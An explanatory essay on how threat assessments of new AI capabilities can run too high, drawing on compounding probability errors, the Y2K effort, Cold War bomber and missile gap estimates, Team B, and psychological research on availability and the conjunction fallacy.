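# How overestimating new AI capabilities affects defensive planning

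## What a threat assessment estimates and how it can be too high

A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely a given actor is to cause a given harm by given means, and how large the harm would be. Governments assess foreign armies and terrorists, companies assess criminals who might break into their networks, and both now assess artificial intelligence (AI). Defensive planners use these assessments to decide, for example, how much vaccine to stockpile, how many engineers to hire, and which products to keep off the market. An overestimate here means an assessment higher than the evidence available at the time supported.

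Threat assessment is harder for a new technology because defenders have to commit money and people before anyone knows what it can do. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US think tank, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the case of AI, a phrase it takes from that year's International AI Safety Report. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in weak or misdirected measures, but waiting may leave them with harms they can no longer reverse.

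### From a capability to a harm

FAS uses a formula common in American national security work: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, where "threat" covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. To see where errors get in, it helps to cut the formula finer. Take a hospital whose managers hear that a new AI model can find unknown flaws in software. For a criminal gang to shut the hospital down with that model, five things must hold:

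1. The capability exists, for the kind of software the hospital runs.
2. The gang gets access to the model.
3. The gang wants to use it on a hospital, and not on some easier or richer target.
4. The gang can make it work outside the laboratory, on a live network it does not fully understand.
5. The hospital's defence is too weak to stop the attack.

The managers then estimate how much damage the attack would do, which could range from losing an afternoon of appointments to losing a month of surgery. They can get any of these estimates wrong. They may mistake a demonstration on hand-picked examples for evidence of a general ability, assume that any tool that exists can also be bought, or forget that the hospital keeps paper records and offline backups.

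Suppose that each of the five links truly has a probability of 0.5, and that the managers judge each to be 0.7.

| Links counted | True probability (0.5 each) | Judged probability (0.7 each) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 6.3% | 24.0% | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |

Few people in a meeting would argue over whether a link's probability is 0.7 or 0.5. Yet the result is more than five times too high, and if the managers also overstate the size of the harm by 40 per cent, the expected harm (probability times size) is about seven and a half times too high. Underestimates compound too. At 0.3 for each link, the product is 0.24 per cent, roughly thirteen times too low. Errors in different directions partly cancel; for example, judgements of 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 give 2.2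 per cent, which is not far from the true value. The error is large when all the judgements are wrong in the same direction, which is likely if one impressive demonstration influenced them all.

FAS warns against reading its formula as a literal equation because the factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, and weaknesses shift as defenders respond. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier links hold. The hospital's defence is more likely to fail against a gang skilled enough to have come this far than against an average gang, so a manager who uses the average figure will underestimate the probability at that link.

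### Terms for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the group changes from month to month. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and they contain what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The access link is then close to certain for anyone with adequate computers, and the developer cannot take the model back.

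A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions. It provides evidence mainly about the first link, and even that evidence is sometimes weak. FAS gives the example of a model that scores highly on virology questions, which doesn't show that it can help someone carry out harmful biological work. A model may also solve a hard problem once and then fail on a closely related one. Low scores can mislead too, because some dangers appear only when people connect the model to other tools or when a determined user works with it. The 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was about this gap between test results and real attacks.

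Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. This comparison matters more than the model's own test score. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 12 of 100 complete it with the model. The uplift is two percentage points, even if the model answers every question on a written test correctly. An assessor who credits the model with all 12 successes overestimates the uplift, because 10 would have happened anyway.

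### Overestimates, failed forecasts and safety margins

Overestimating a threat means believing it is greater than the evidence supports. People also say "they overestimated the threat" when a forecast event did not happen, or when a defender deliberately built more protection than the best estimate called for, but neither of these shows that the estimate was too high.

If a forecast attack does not happen, the estimate of its probability was not necessarily too high. If one forecaster gives an attack a 17 per cent chance this year and another gives it 3 per cent, both think a year without an attack is more likely, at 83 and 97 per cent. Such a year therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. An attack would not prove the lower estimate wrong either, since events with a 3 per cent chance happen about three times in a hundred.

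It takes many forecasts to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 17 in 100 of the events to which they give a 17 per cent chance occur. Over a hundred comparable and independent cases, the two forecasters above would expect 17 attacks and 3 attacks, so the record would soon show which was closer. Even ten cases in a row without an attack would be some evidence for the lower figure, since the chance of such a run is about 73 per cent if that figure is right and 16 per cent if the higher one is. However, defenders seldom have a hundred comparable cases, especially for catastrophes. They are left to go back to the evidence available at the time and ask, for each link, what tests had already found, what people had looked for without finding, and whether the stated probability followed from any of it.

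A safety margin is protection deliberately added beyond what the best estimate requires. An engineer who expects a three-metre flood and builds a four-metre wall has not overestimated the flood, and how much margin makes sense depends on what the wall costs and what it protects. Planners can be misled when analysts include a margin in the estimate without saying so. If five analysts each assess one link of the hospital's chain and raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.7 to be safe, the planner receives an overall estimate of 17 per cent instead of 3, takes it for a best estimate, and adds another margin. A worst-case estimate goes further still, filling each gap in knowledge with the most dangerous possibility.

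### The year-2000 fault and the prevention problem

Judging an estimate afterwards is even harder when the defenders acted on it, because a danger averted by preparation looks the same as one that never existed. The best-known case of this "prevention problem" is the year-2000 computer fault, or Y2K. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so many systems could read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies searched their software for the fault and repaired or replaced it. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) includes both the view that everyone overreacted and the accounts of technicians who had prepared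 well in advance.

There is good evidence that the fault was real. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed failures that occurred despite the repairs. A ground station for intelligence satellites could not process data and returned to full operation only on 3 January, and a system that warns airports of dangerous wind shifts stopped for about two hours at eight sites. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, received at least 50,475 claims with service dates of 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of them to medical providers that had not upgraded their systems. The Medicare case comes close to a comparison between the prepared and the unprepared, and it shows both that the unrepaired systems failed and that the consequence was a lot of returned paperwork.

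John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort from the White House, thought that doing nothing would have led to far worse problems. In an interview with the US government's International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said that without the work the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. He also cited Los Angeles County, which had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also judged the spending necessary. These judgements come from people who led or oversaw the work, though the county did base its estimate on an inspection of its systems.

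The case against the Y2K spending comes mainly from places that did less. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and confined its repairs to critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, as did many small firms in rich countries. None of them suffered serious failures. This contradicted the forecast of the US Senate committee, which early in 1999 had expected only "a bump in the road" in the United States and the most serious effects abroad, with particular concern for Russian nuclear power and missile systems, according to Internet Scout's summary, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1999, so he too was defending a position.

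Defenders of the effort reply that the laggards were not a clean comparison. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, points out that software makers distributed their patches worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. Late starters also paid less for the same work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body under United Nations auspices, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents later, once automated tools had improved. The Senate committee reported that many countries had set their computer clocks back or switched to manual operation for the night, and that some failures were never made public. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

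Quiggin found the reply about borrowed knowledge weak. If the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, American research could not have protected Italy, and if it could, it might have protected Australia too. Lower dependence on computers is not a sufficient explanation either. The Cooperation Center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the center found no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters. Still, somebody had to go first, since the early starters' spending produced the cheap tools and the lists of harmless equipment.

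Quiggin and Koskinen disagreed less than it seems. Quiggin accepted that a few critical systems, which had to run without a break, needed repair in advance. For everything else he favoured "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it. Koskinen granted that smaller organisations with simple systems could deal with the problem late and cheaply, and insisted only that large banks and agencies could not. Surveys taken before the date change support both men, since over 70 per cent of companies said they had already met Y2K faults and the public had noticed almost none. The evidence is consistent with a real danger in large financial and administrative systems and a response that extended well beyond them.

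The clearest high estimate concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. The Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the figure to 0.001 per cent, two or three thousand times lower. Whether the original projection was an overestimate depends on when someone held it. Koskinen recalled that when he took the job in 1998, neither the chip makers nor the power companies could tell him how large the problem was, and a high figure was then hard to rule out. Lifts had seemed at risk until about a year of testing showed that they were not. Quiggin held that the evidence against a general catastrophe was decisive by the middle of 1999, when organisations had begun their 2000 financial years without any reported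 failure of a critical system. Repairs already made may partly explain that absence of failures. After a national effort that it estimated had cost 12 billion Australian dollars, the Australian government published a 17-page closing report that did not compare costs and benefits.

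## How missing information produced high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

American intelligence agencies in the 1950s could not examine Soviet weapons the way an engineer during the Y2K effort could remove and test a suspect embedded chip. The Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its bomber factories and missile sites, published little about either, and sometimes lied. The agencies still had to tell the president how many Soviet aircraft and missiles could reach American cities, and how many would be able to in five years. They did so in National Intelligence Estimates, papers in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department and the armed services set out a common view and footnoted their disagreements. Twice within a decade they predicted a Soviet force several times larger than the one that appeared. Politicians and journalists called the first supposed Soviet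 lead the "bomber gap" and the second the "missile gap".

### The bomber gap

Western observers first saw the Bison, a Soviet heavy jet bomber, in 1954. It seemed to come close to the American B-52, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history. At the Aviation Day display near Moscow in July 1955, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more. Observers thought they had seen 28 aircraft when there were 18. Western analysts extrapolated from the 28 and judged that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960.

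This trick explains only part of the high estimate, though later accounts blamed the bomber gap on it. If the analysts scaled up in proportion, a correct count of 18 would still have given them an estimate of more than 500 bombers. Most of the error came from assuming that Soviet factories would build bombers at the rate an ambitious air force would want.

A year later the agencies made a similar mistake with better evidence. In July 1956 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, as if the bombers were spread evenly among them, but the 30 aircraft were the whole Bison fleet. The airfield probably received new bombers from the factory, so counting aircraft there was especially likely to make a small fleet look large.

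From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Raymond Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft. He blames a shortage of information combined with wrong assumptions about what the Soviet military "required". American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and assumed that Soviet planners did too. In 1954 they expected the Soviet air force to have 850 tankers by 1959, although it had no experience of refuelling in flight, and it acquired about 70. The agencies also expected the number of medium bombers, which could reach Europe but not most of America, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice that many.

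Evidence about Soviet factories corrected the high bomber estimates. Howard Stoertz, who joined the estimating staff in 1956, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the expected bombers were not appearing in Soviet units and did not seem to be leaving the factories. In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's board of estimates, wrote that the Bison programme appeared to be ending. The Air Force replied a month later that production might be continuing in three cities that no U-2 had photographed. One of these cities went unchecked until December 1959, when a British pilot flew a U-2 over the Kuybyshev bomber factory and a major bomber base and found neither the aircraft nor the capacity to build them.

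By then the United States had responded. The Air Force pressed for faster B-52 production, and its bomber fleet peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft after it bought over 2,000 medium-range B-47s and almost 750 B-52s. Not all of these purchases resulted from the false estimate. The B-47 was already flying in 1955, and the Air Force had concluded from the Second World War that money was better spent on a striking force than on air defence. It would have wanted a large fleet anyway, but the supposed Soviet fleet gave it a strong argument for one.

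### The missile gap

The first American forecasts of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets able to reach the United States from Soviet territory, were close to what happened, according to Garthoff. Between October 1954 and March 1957, the agencies expected these missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These events were strong evidence that Soviet rockets worked, but they gave almost no indication of how many the Soviet Union intended to build. The agencies nonetheless brought the expected date forward to 1958 or 1959. According to Garthoff, in December 1957 they projected 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. According to other accounts, they projected only ten prototypes for the first year, and the figure of 500 came from an August 1958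 estimate for 1961 or 1962.

Sputnik surprised President Eisenhower less than it surprised the public, because the CIA had warned him for years about Soviet plans to go into space (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, 2017). On 7 November 1957, however, he received the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), which made the danger look much more urgent. Usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, it began as one of several studies of whether the government should build shelters for civilians, and more than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the document. But the panel also drew on Air Force estimates of a Soviet force of hundreds of ICBMs, or even a thousand, and called for a 50 per cent increase in military spending.

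Eisenhower kept the report secret and largely ignored it, but its conclusions leaked to the press. When Congress reprinted it, the Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) wrote that few documents had influenced American strategic thinking as much.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history declassified in 2011, CIA analysts examined such statements and accepted the claim as fact in a June 1959 paper. Also in 1959, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones.

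John F. Kennedy raised the missile gap in August 1958, as a senator seeking re-election, and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower had reasons to doubt the gap but did not want to reveal the U-2 flights. He arranged a briefing for Kennedy in July 1960, but Kennedy kept raising the gap. Historians disagree about what Kennedy believed by then.

The table compares the projections with the numbers later analysis established. The figures for 1955 to 1957 come from Garthoff, those for February 1960 to June 1961 from Parkinson and Potter, and those for September 1961 from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of that month's estimate. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, the pads from which missiles could be fired, rather than missiles, because missiles in storage posed no threat.

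| Date of estimate | What it projected | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later known count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | | | 150 at most, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | up to 500 | | | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end | 4 |
| August 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
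| September 1961 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | | 91 |

Even short-term forecasts were far too high. In the summer of 1960, the CIA expected 150 Soviet launchers within a year, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy's forecast was the closest, but it was still more than twelve times the actual number.

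### Why the agencies disagreed

In the February 1960 estimate, the agencies based the low figures on the output of one missile factory and the high figures on the output of two. They calculated how much Soviet industry could produce and assumed it would produce that much. The analysts also assumed that, because a large missile force would clearly have been useful to the Soviet leaders, the leaders had decided to build one with the missile they had.

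U.S. intelligence agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Moscow chose to deploy only a handful of SS-6s, as Americans called the first Soviet ICBM, and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and burned a super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Parkinson and Potter regard ignorance of Moscow's decision as the main flaw in the 1960 estimate. They also partly defend the analysts, because the best evidence available was that the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, and governments don't usually keep testing a missile they don't plan to use.

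The agencies disagreed about how large a force the Soviet leaders wanted. The Army and Navy chose the low end of the range for mid-1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for that round shows that State Department and Joint Staff intelligence went higher because they thought Soviet planners would consider a larger force worth the extra effort. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority over the United States, not just enough force to deter an attack. Photographs of factories could not disprove that belief, which led almost automatically to a higher estimate.

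US agencies drew opposite conclusions from a long break in Soviet ICBM flight tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took it as a sign of technical trouble. The Air Force took it to mean that the missile had no remaining problems and was already being deployed. A panel of outside engineers and officers advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 further tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met that August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies, including the Air Force, gave up the idea that the Soviets were running a crash programme. The panel still allowed for 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

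In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do as well as what it could do. The change was sensible, but it came just as the estimates fell and an election approached. The year before, Gates's predecessor had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. At a hearing a week after Gates's testimony, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, answered repeatedly that the agency also had more evidence than before, but many senators were not convinced.

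After the hearing, the agencies reviewed every suspected missile base. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed none as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a 500-missile programme would require as many as 500,000 construction workers. They could understand why U-2 photographs had missed individual sites, but not why there was no sign of a project that large. The Air Force concluded instead that American intelligence was looking in the wrong places.

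Both answers were possible because so much of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. Suppose that it has ten missile complexes, and that photographs cover a tenth of the territory where they might be. If the complexes are scattered independently of the coverage, the chance of missing all ten is about 35 per cent. If the photographs cover half the territory, the chance is about one in a thousand. In early 1960, photographs showing no missiles were therefore weak evidence against a strong belief about Soviet intentions. But they did not support that belief either. By August, after the 1960 search, the Air Force expected 700 launchers in mid-1963, up from 640 in the previous estimate. The December 1957 estimate was a guess made with very little evidence, but the Air Force's later figures are harder to defend because they rose after a search that had found almost nothing.

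The services also had budgets at stake, and Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate suited each service's short-term interests. But a service's interest in an estimate doesn't prove the estimate wrong, and the CIA's figure was also several times too high.

### The evidence of 1961

U-2 flights could not settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and flights over the country ended. In August, a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space, which were less detailed than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA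 and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed, though he also warned that many missiles would come later.

The agencies lowered their estimate gradually. In June 1961 they still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, and wrote that they could not tell whether the lack of evidence meant they had missed the missiles or there were few to find. Better photographs that summer let them identify two missile complexes and rule out many suspected areas. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

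Even the sharply reduced estimate was several times the true number. The intelligence agencies had said that it allowed for a few undiscovered sites. They made the reduction only for the weapon where the new evidence justified it. The same photographs had confirmed about 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union for medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, so the agencies raised their forecast for that part of the force. Garthoff shows that the raised forecast was still too low. In 1960 the agencies had expected about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the eventual number was 709. The Soviet Union had built many missiles, but most could not reach the United States.

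American missile production went ahead even though Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that he had seen no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In a 1967 speech described by the website Weapons and Warfare, he said that the Soviet Union had few of these missiles in 1961 but had the technology and factories to make many more. Because the administration could not be sure of Soviet intentions, it had built Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles for submarines as insurance. On this account, the build-up was a safety margin, not simply the result of a false count. But the margin was also calculated from Soviet capacity, and estimators had already gone wrong by relying on that, so McNamara's explanation does not show that the margin was the right size. The same year, President Lyndon Johnson told a private gathering that before satellites, the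 United States had been "building things we didn't need to build".

### Forecasts that were too low

The September 1961 forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was good, as the actual number was 91. The agencies declined to give any figure for later years, saying they had not yet reconsidered the Soviet programme in light of the new evidence. The longer forecasts they later made in the 1960s tended to be too low. Soviet deployment paused at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and then grew rapidly. By 1971 there were about 1,450, the number the Air Force had once predicted for 1966.

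Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, argued in a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", that the CIA had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployment. He believed the United States was letting the Soviet Union gain superiority as a result. His argument contradicted the common view, formed during the missile gap, that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat.

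The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, an official history, agrees with Wohlstetter that the estimates of the 1960s were too low. They were off by about as many launchers as the earlier estimates, which had been too high, but the history adds that the later error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force. Overestimating a force of 91 launchers by 300 gives more than four times the true number, while underestimating a force of 1,450 by 300 gives a figure only about a fifth too low. A planner deciding whether a Soviet first strike could succeed needs the number of launchers, while someone judging the analysts' skill would give more weight to the proportion.

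A record of low forecasts was not enough to support Wohlstetter's conclusion about superiority, because launchers were only one of several measures of strength. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, put the American advantage in nuclear warheads at six to one. An official review in 1979 found that the agencies' estimates in the 1970s had been broadly right about when missiles with several warheads would enter service, but that the agencies had been too slow to recognize how quickly Soviet accuracy would improve.

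The official history attributes the agencies' later underestimates to a change in Soviet policy. Khrushchev had held military spending fairly steady, but the leaders who removed him in 1964 were willing to sacrifice much more to match or exceed the American missile force. The agencies may have overcorrected out of embarrassment over the missile gap, but analysts who expected Khrushchev's restraint to continue would have estimated too low anyway. The medium-range forecasts are also evidence against a general habit of lowering estimates. As satellites photographed new sites, the agencies raised their forecast of the eventual force to between 550 and 650 launchers in 1962, and to between 700 and 750 in 1963, which was correct.

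### Team B

Wohlstetter's article strengthened a campaign against the CIA's estimates. In 1975 a board of presidential advisers asked for a rival assessment by outsiders. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused because he doubted that a temporary group could do better than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976. Sixteen outside experts, divided into three panels, examined the same secret material as the government's analysts. One panel studied Soviet air defences and another studied missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategy and objectives. "Team B" usually refers to this third panel.

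Pipes's panel concluded that the official estimates had persistently underrated Soviet power and aggressiveness. It cited some real errors, such as the agencies' 1970 estimate of the Soviet military budget, which was about half the true figure. The panel argued that later estimates still started from that estimate. It also accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, a fault that had distorted the bomber estimates. The panel thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

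Several of the panel's own estimates were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1970s, reviewed the panel's claims about particular weapons and judged them all wrong. Pipes continued to defend the exercise and said in 2003 that later evidence had fully confirmed his view of Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed with him on the main questions but accepted that the report contained mistakes.

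Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains why both sides could claim to be right. Hardly anyone disputed that Soviet officers planned to seize every advantage if war came, but there was much evidence that Soviet political leaders were anxious to avoid one. The panel treated good evidence of a plan for fighting a war as evidence of an intention to risk one. Analysts made a similar mistake in 1960, when they had good evidence of a missile and inferred that the Soviet Union had decided to deploy it in large numbers.

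Team B looks like a clearer case of overcorrection than the forecasts of the 1960s, since its members started from a list of low estimates and ended with estimates that were too high. But its strategy panel might have reached the same conclusions whatever the earlier record had been. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, objected that the panel consisted entirely of people who had built careers on alarm about the Soviet Union. The panel's findings leaked after the 1976 election and helped justify the American military build-up that began under President Carter and accelerated under President Reagan.

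An earlier error in one direction is a reason to re-examine the assumption that caused it, but there is little reason to move every number the other way. The Backfire forecast depended on factories and orders for that aircraft, and the undercount of missiles in the 1960s was little evidence about either. The September 1961 estimate is a better model because the agencies lowered the figure for ICBMs, raised the figure for medium-range missiles, and gave no figures for later years until they had done the analysis.

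These cases can't show how often threat assessments are too high. The successive missile estimates came from the same offices using much of the same evidence, so they are closer to one repeated error than to several independent ones. The bomber and missile gaps are also famous because they became political issues. Garthoff lists less famous mistakes from the 1950s that went both ways. The agencies predicted too many submarines and an aircraft carrier force that did not appear, but they underestimated the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s, military spending in the middle of the decade, and the production of uranium for bombs. The limited evidence available to Garthoff suggested that Soviet intelligence also considerably exaggerated the West's strength and its readiness to start a war.

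## Why new and vivid threats seem more probable than they are

The missile estimators of the 1950s filled gaps in their evidence with assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate probabilities when they have no cases to count. Several of their experiments suggest that people overestimate the probability of a new danger when it is easy to picture. Others suggest the opposite, and some of the best-known results failed to replicate.

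### Ease of recall

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested this with recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

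Their better-known experiment is weaker evidence. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. However, the experimenters picked the five from the only eight English consonants that are more common in third place. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common in first place, and answered accordingly, would also have been wrong. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German and did not find the errors that availability predicts.

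In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to danger by asking people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. They could not correct these errors even when told to.

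The answers also depended heavily on the first number people heard. Botulism, a form of food poisoning, killed about two Americans a year. People who first heard the death toll from motor accidents estimated an average of 379 botulism deaths, while people who first heard the much lower toll from electrocution estimated an average of 88. Both averages come from a copy of the study's results posted on GitHub (richarddmorey, *Rip of Lichtenstein et al 1978's table 5*). A new danger has no official statistics, so the first published estimate may have a similar influence.

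Textbooks often cite the 1978 study as proof that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic dangers. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for studies that had repeated both its survey and its measure of media coverage, and found one in Germany and one in Switzerland. In all three countries the media over-reported dramatic deaths. In the American newspaper the 1978 team analysed, homicide appeared 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide was more common. But only the American participants overestimated dramatic causes. Across the three studies, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about seven to one.

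In Pachur's study, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates. Pachur compared rankings, which can miss errors in the size of an estimate, and he did not study how risky the hazards felt. Still, the claim that news coverage distorts estimates now looks doubtful for familiar causes of death. Almost nobody knows a victim of a new kind of attack, so people might rely on news reports, or they might conclude that such attacks do not happen.

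### Detailed scenarios

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. People often judge otherwise, and in 1983 Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they had tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

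Tversky and Kahneman thought people found it easier to judge how likely a cause was to lead to an effect than how likely the two were to happen together. An invasion would probably have led to a break in relations, and that high probability raised people's estimates for the two events together. In another question, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and an unrelated man's heart attack, the share fell to 29 per cent.

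Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that they therefore could not have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". It also means that no forecaster gave two inconsistent answers. The two averages could not both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The first group may never have thought of an invasion of Poland, in which case 0.14 per cent may have been too low and 0.47 per cent the better estimate.

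Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of this research, argued that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman also found several ways of asking the question that reduced the errors. This suggests that planners could ask, "In how many of a hundred similar years would this happen?"

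Scenarios can also make a threat look too small. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people overestimate the probability of outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. An attack plan with five steps, each 80 per cent likely to succeed, works about a third of the time. If a network has ten independent weaknesses, each with a 4 per cent chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of a breach is also about a third. Yet the plan sounds likely to work and the network sounds safe. A defender may therefore overestimate the chance that a widely discussed attack will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible attacks will.

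Listing the ways something could happen also raises its estimated probability, an effect psychologists call unpacking. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that Stanford students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58 per cent on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. Tversky and Koehler explain this with support theory, in which the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence a description brings to mind. Dividing A into A₁ and A₂ brings more evidence to mind, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

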